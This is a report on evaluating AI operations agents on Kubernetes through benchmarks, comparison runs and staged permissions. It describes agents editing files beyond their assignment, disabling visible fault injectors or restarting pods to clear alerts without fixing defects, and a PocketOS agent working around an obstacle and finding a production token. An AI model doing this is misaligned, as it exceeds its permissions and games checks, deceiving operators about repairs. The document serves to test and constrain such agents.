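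| Two agents on one task | Both saw the same open task and started on it | Make agents claim a task first, so that the platform refuses the second claim |
| Work beyond the assignment | Agents rewrote files and commented on issues that were not theirs | List in each checklist what the agent may do and must never do |

The first fix removes memories from earlier runs, but a value can still go out of date during a run. Keeping the state in files also guards against forgetting, as happened in the earlier Proxmox experiment when the four agents' short memory lost the user's requirements. The second fix works only if a refused agent moves on instead of retrying, and Vik had to make sure that his agents did. His third fix is the weakest because it is only text in a prompt, whereas file permissions would have enforced it.

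The account is self-reported and undated, and it contains no logs or counts. Most of the agents only read data and wrote summaries, and the health agent reported services that were down but did not repair them. The three problems are likely to occur on larger systems too, since they come from how agents remember and share work, but we can't estimate from this account how often they would occur there or how much damage they would do.

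### How the live test suites work

A team that wants harder and more varied problems can use a ready-made test suite. AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym each install a sample application on a real Kubernetes cluster, break something, let an agent work on the problem and check the result. They differ in how they break things and what they count as success.

AIOpsLab divides each incident into four separate problems: detecting the fault, locating it, explaining it and repairing it. It compares the agent's diagnosis with a fixed label. Clark and colleagues, who built SREGym, object that agents often give a correct diagnosis in words that don't match the label, and that engineers handle an incident as one continuous job rather than as separate problems.

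**ITBench** started with 102 scenarios, covering security compliance and cloud costs as well as operations. It injects faults with scripts, and 6 of its 36 operations scenarios use Chaos Mesh. If Chaos Mesh is dropping network packets, the cluster has no defect to find, and the only real repair is to stop Chaos Mesh. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the operations scenarios.

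**SREGym** has 90 problems, most of which contain a planted defect that the agent can repair, such as a wrong port number, a missing setting or a faulty version of a program. The agent first submits a diagnosis. A language model then answers nine yes-or-no questions about it, three each on the faulty component, the kind of fault and the extent of the damage. The diagnosis needs seven yeses to pass, so it fails if it gets one of the three areas entirely wrong. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdicts matched a human expert's 95% of the time. To grade the repair, an ordinary program checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

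Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with models from early 2026. The table shows the best result in each category from runs without unrelated disturbances. These results often came from different agents.

| SREGym problems | Right diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 72.6% | 78.5% | 60.7% |
| 34 taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench | 76.5% | 83.3% | 63.7% |
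| 43 new problems with similar faults | 81.4% | 80.6% | 70.5% |
| 13 with new kinds of failure | 38.5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |

The problems in the last row include failing hardware. In one, a disk returned occasional read errors and the databases on that machine crashed. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested examining the disk. Others combine two causes, such as a program that retries too often and a hidden limit on its processing power. The agents usually found the first cause but never recognised how the two interacted.

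Agents still repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and the conditions. Sometimes they applied a standard remedy for a familiar symptom, or kept trying because the failure persisted.

The figures for the 13 new problems are rough, since each agent had only 39 runs. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired the problem in 28.2% of runs without added disturbances and 48.7% of runs with them. That is a difference of eight runs, and one would expect disturbances to lower the rate.

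A separate leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, tests newer models, but only on diagnosis. Agents examine saved data from Kubernetes incidents. In late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 had led with 47% at the launch in May. In one example, the correct diagnosis is a network rule that blocks the shop's front end (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

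Under this scoring, an agent earns points only if it names every true cause, and it loses points for anything extra. By contrast, Sebin and colleagues measured only the share of true causes that an agent found, because their agents could name no more than three to five suspects. Strict scoring also means that an agent has to ignore the test equipment. According to an article on Hugging Face, naming the Chaos Mesh controller alongside the true cause counts as a false positive, even though Chaos Mesh may have produced the fault.

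### Faults that vanish on restart

A real fault in the declared state usually survives a restart. If a deployment contains the wrong port number, Kubernetes starts every new pod with that number. A test suite can instead put the fault into the running program and leave the declaration correct. Kubernetes then replaces the broken pod with a healthy one as soon as an agent restarts it.

STRATUS benefited from this in ITBench, where a restart was enough for eight of the 18 repair problems. Clark and colleagues point out that a restart clears the alert without fixing the defect. If STRATUS's nine successes include all eight of those problems, it solved only one of the other ten.

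Restarting is sometimes a legitimate repair. Chen and colleagues argue that a repair often doesn't require knowing the root cause, because restarting a faulty program or moving work off a faulty machine can restore service while engineers investigate. This is common practice. But an agent that has learned from its tests that restarts nearly always work may use them where they only hide the problem, as in the flash-sale example.

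Another weakness of AIOpsLab and ITBench is that the programs that inject the faults run as recognisable pods, so an agent can find them and switch them off. SREGym hides its injectors from the agents, and its final check examines the system rather than the alerts. A reader with a home lab can do something similar by restarting every pod after an agent reports success, then restoring the fault by hand and restarting every pod again. If the second restart clears the fault, the problem does not test diagnosis.

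### What would have happened without the agent

Some incidents end by themselves, as when Kubernetes replaces a crashed pod or a surge in traffic passes. Suppose an agent handles 100 incidents and 80 services are healthy half an hour later. If 70 would have recovered anyway, the agent saved ten. If 90 would have recovered, it made matters worse. The resolution rate is 80% in both cases, so measuring the agent's effect requires comparison runs without it.

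Odmark and colleagues show how a poor comparison can mislead. Their agent, Emily, could look up reports of similar past incidents before starting work. In its production records, incidents with a relevant report went 19% better than those without one. But a relevant report existed only if Emily had already worked on a similar problem, so these incidents were probably easier for it anyway.

The researchers then injected the same faults with the look-up on and off. The look-up's advantage shrank to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, about 5% of the score without it, and was no longer statistically significant. Small samples had also been misleading. For one fault, a limit on processing power, the estimated benefit was 17 points after three runs per condition, 9 after twenty, and −3 after forty.

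The past reports that looked most similar to that fault were mostly about memory limits, and Emily tended to apply the memory remedy to a processor problem. For another fault, a missing entry in a file of secrets, the past reports matched the cause and helped reliably. An archive of lab incidents can therefore help an agent with some faults and distract it with others.

Odmark and colleagues argue that the field needs comparisons with the agent disabled, but in their own experiment they disabled only the look-up. Their result shows why a control matters, but it doesn't show whether Emily was better than no agent.

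*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much customer traffic failed or was slow while an agent responded to faults, and compared this with a run in which nobody intervened. The test injected about 60 faults in an hour into each of three live applications, with around six active at a time. The agent received the accumulated alerts every two minutes. Each fault disappeared after four to twelve minutes whether or not the agent had repaired it.

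| | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Agent designs tested | 9 | 9 |
| Designs with more customer impact than doing nothing | 5 | 1 |
| Customer impact, where doing nothing is 100% | 87% to 151% | 77% to 101% |
| Faults repaired while still active | at most 2.3% | at most 2.3% |

A simple rule-based program without a language model repaired 2.4% of the faults, slightly more than any agent, but customer impact was 111%. The best overall score was 41.3 out of 100, mostly from grouping alerts and finding causes.

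Chance probably explains part of the spread in customer impact. One design, ORBIT, appears to have changed nothing, since the results include no risk figure for its actions, yet its impact was 93% with one model and 99% with the other. Differences of a few points may therefore mean little, though an impact of 151% is harder to attribute to chance. Measuring the variation would require several runs without an agent.

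The test is also harsher than ordinary operations. Tian and colleagues set the fault rate to stress the agents, and a good repair that takes fifteen minutes gets no credit. One design scored 38.9 in runs with five faults and 25.4 in the full test. SREGym's 78.5% and this test's 2.4% each apply to their own conditions, and the figure for a real cluster is probably somewhere between them.

### Four stages of authority

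A team can use these tests to decide how much an agent may do. A cautious approach has four stages, and agents must pass a test before moving to the next one.

| Stage | What the agents may do | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read data and write diagnoses | Inject known faults among harmless disturbances, and compare each diagnosis with the fault |
| Propose | Suggest exact commands for people to run | Compare the suggestions with what engineers did, and refuse some of them to see how the agents react |
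| Make reversible changes | Run a short list of commands that the harness can undo | Compare runs with and without the agents, and force an undo halfway to check that the old state returns |
| Act more widely | Run further kinds of command, with approval for anything irreversible | Keep measuring, and withdraw a permission after a harmful action |

The refusals in the second stage matter because the agent at PocketOS responded to an obstacle by looking for a way around it. For this purpose, Odmark and colleagues built a program that simulates a human approver, with an adjustable delay and refusal rate. A good agent tries a different approach after a refusal rather than repeating the request.

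Emily, which its developers say has run on a production cluster for six months, has three levels of authority. It can read freely, make limited changes alone and make riskier ones with approval. Before a limited change, a separate program saves the current state. After the change, the program monitors the service for some seconds and reverses the change if the service gets worse. After two reversals in the same incident, a person has to review the third attempt. The monitoring catches a change that breaks the service immediately, but not one that fills a disk by the next morning.

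The team should give agents authority for each kind of action separately, because a hundred successful restarts don't show that an agent can delete things safely. The agents also need to pass the third test together. Seven agents may each be harmless alone, but they form 21 pairs, and any pair can conflict as the two agents in the canary case did. The team should repeat the tests whenever a model, prompt or tool changes, because any of these can change an agent's behaviour.

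### What a clean record proves

Suppose that an agent completes 100 test runs without a harmful action. Its true rate of harmful runs may still be well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

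For 100 runs, the limit is about 3%. At 50 runs a day in production, that would be 1.5 harmful runs a day.

| Clean runs | Highest compatible rate | Harmful runs at that rate, with 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.5 a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every 2 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About one a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. A limit of 1% may be good enough for changes that a team can undo in a minute. For deletions, even one mistake every 20 days would be intolerable, which is a strong argument for keeping human approval for them however well the tests go.

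At 15 minutes each, 3,000 runs take one lab 750 hours, or 31 days of continuous running. If one of those runs is harmful, the team needs about 4,700 in total to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs are harmful. The limit also depends on how much of the harm the team's checks catch. If they catch only half of all harmful actions, 100 runs that look clean are compatible with 6% of runs being harmful.

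Repeating the same few problems doesn't teach the team much. An agent that handles 30 faults correctly 100 times each has 3,000 clean runs, but the team has learned about only 30 situations.

The calculation also assumes that production resembles the test, but a safe lab deliberately differs from production. The PocketOS agent found a forgotten production token, and no number of runs in a lab with only test credentials can show what an agent would do with one. A team can add this hazard by leaving a decoy token where the agents will find it and recording whether they use it, but it can't add hazards that nobody has thought of. If 1% of production runs involve such an unforeseen hazard, an agent with 50 runs a day will meet one every two days on average, and 3,000 clean lab runs provide no evidence of how it will respond.
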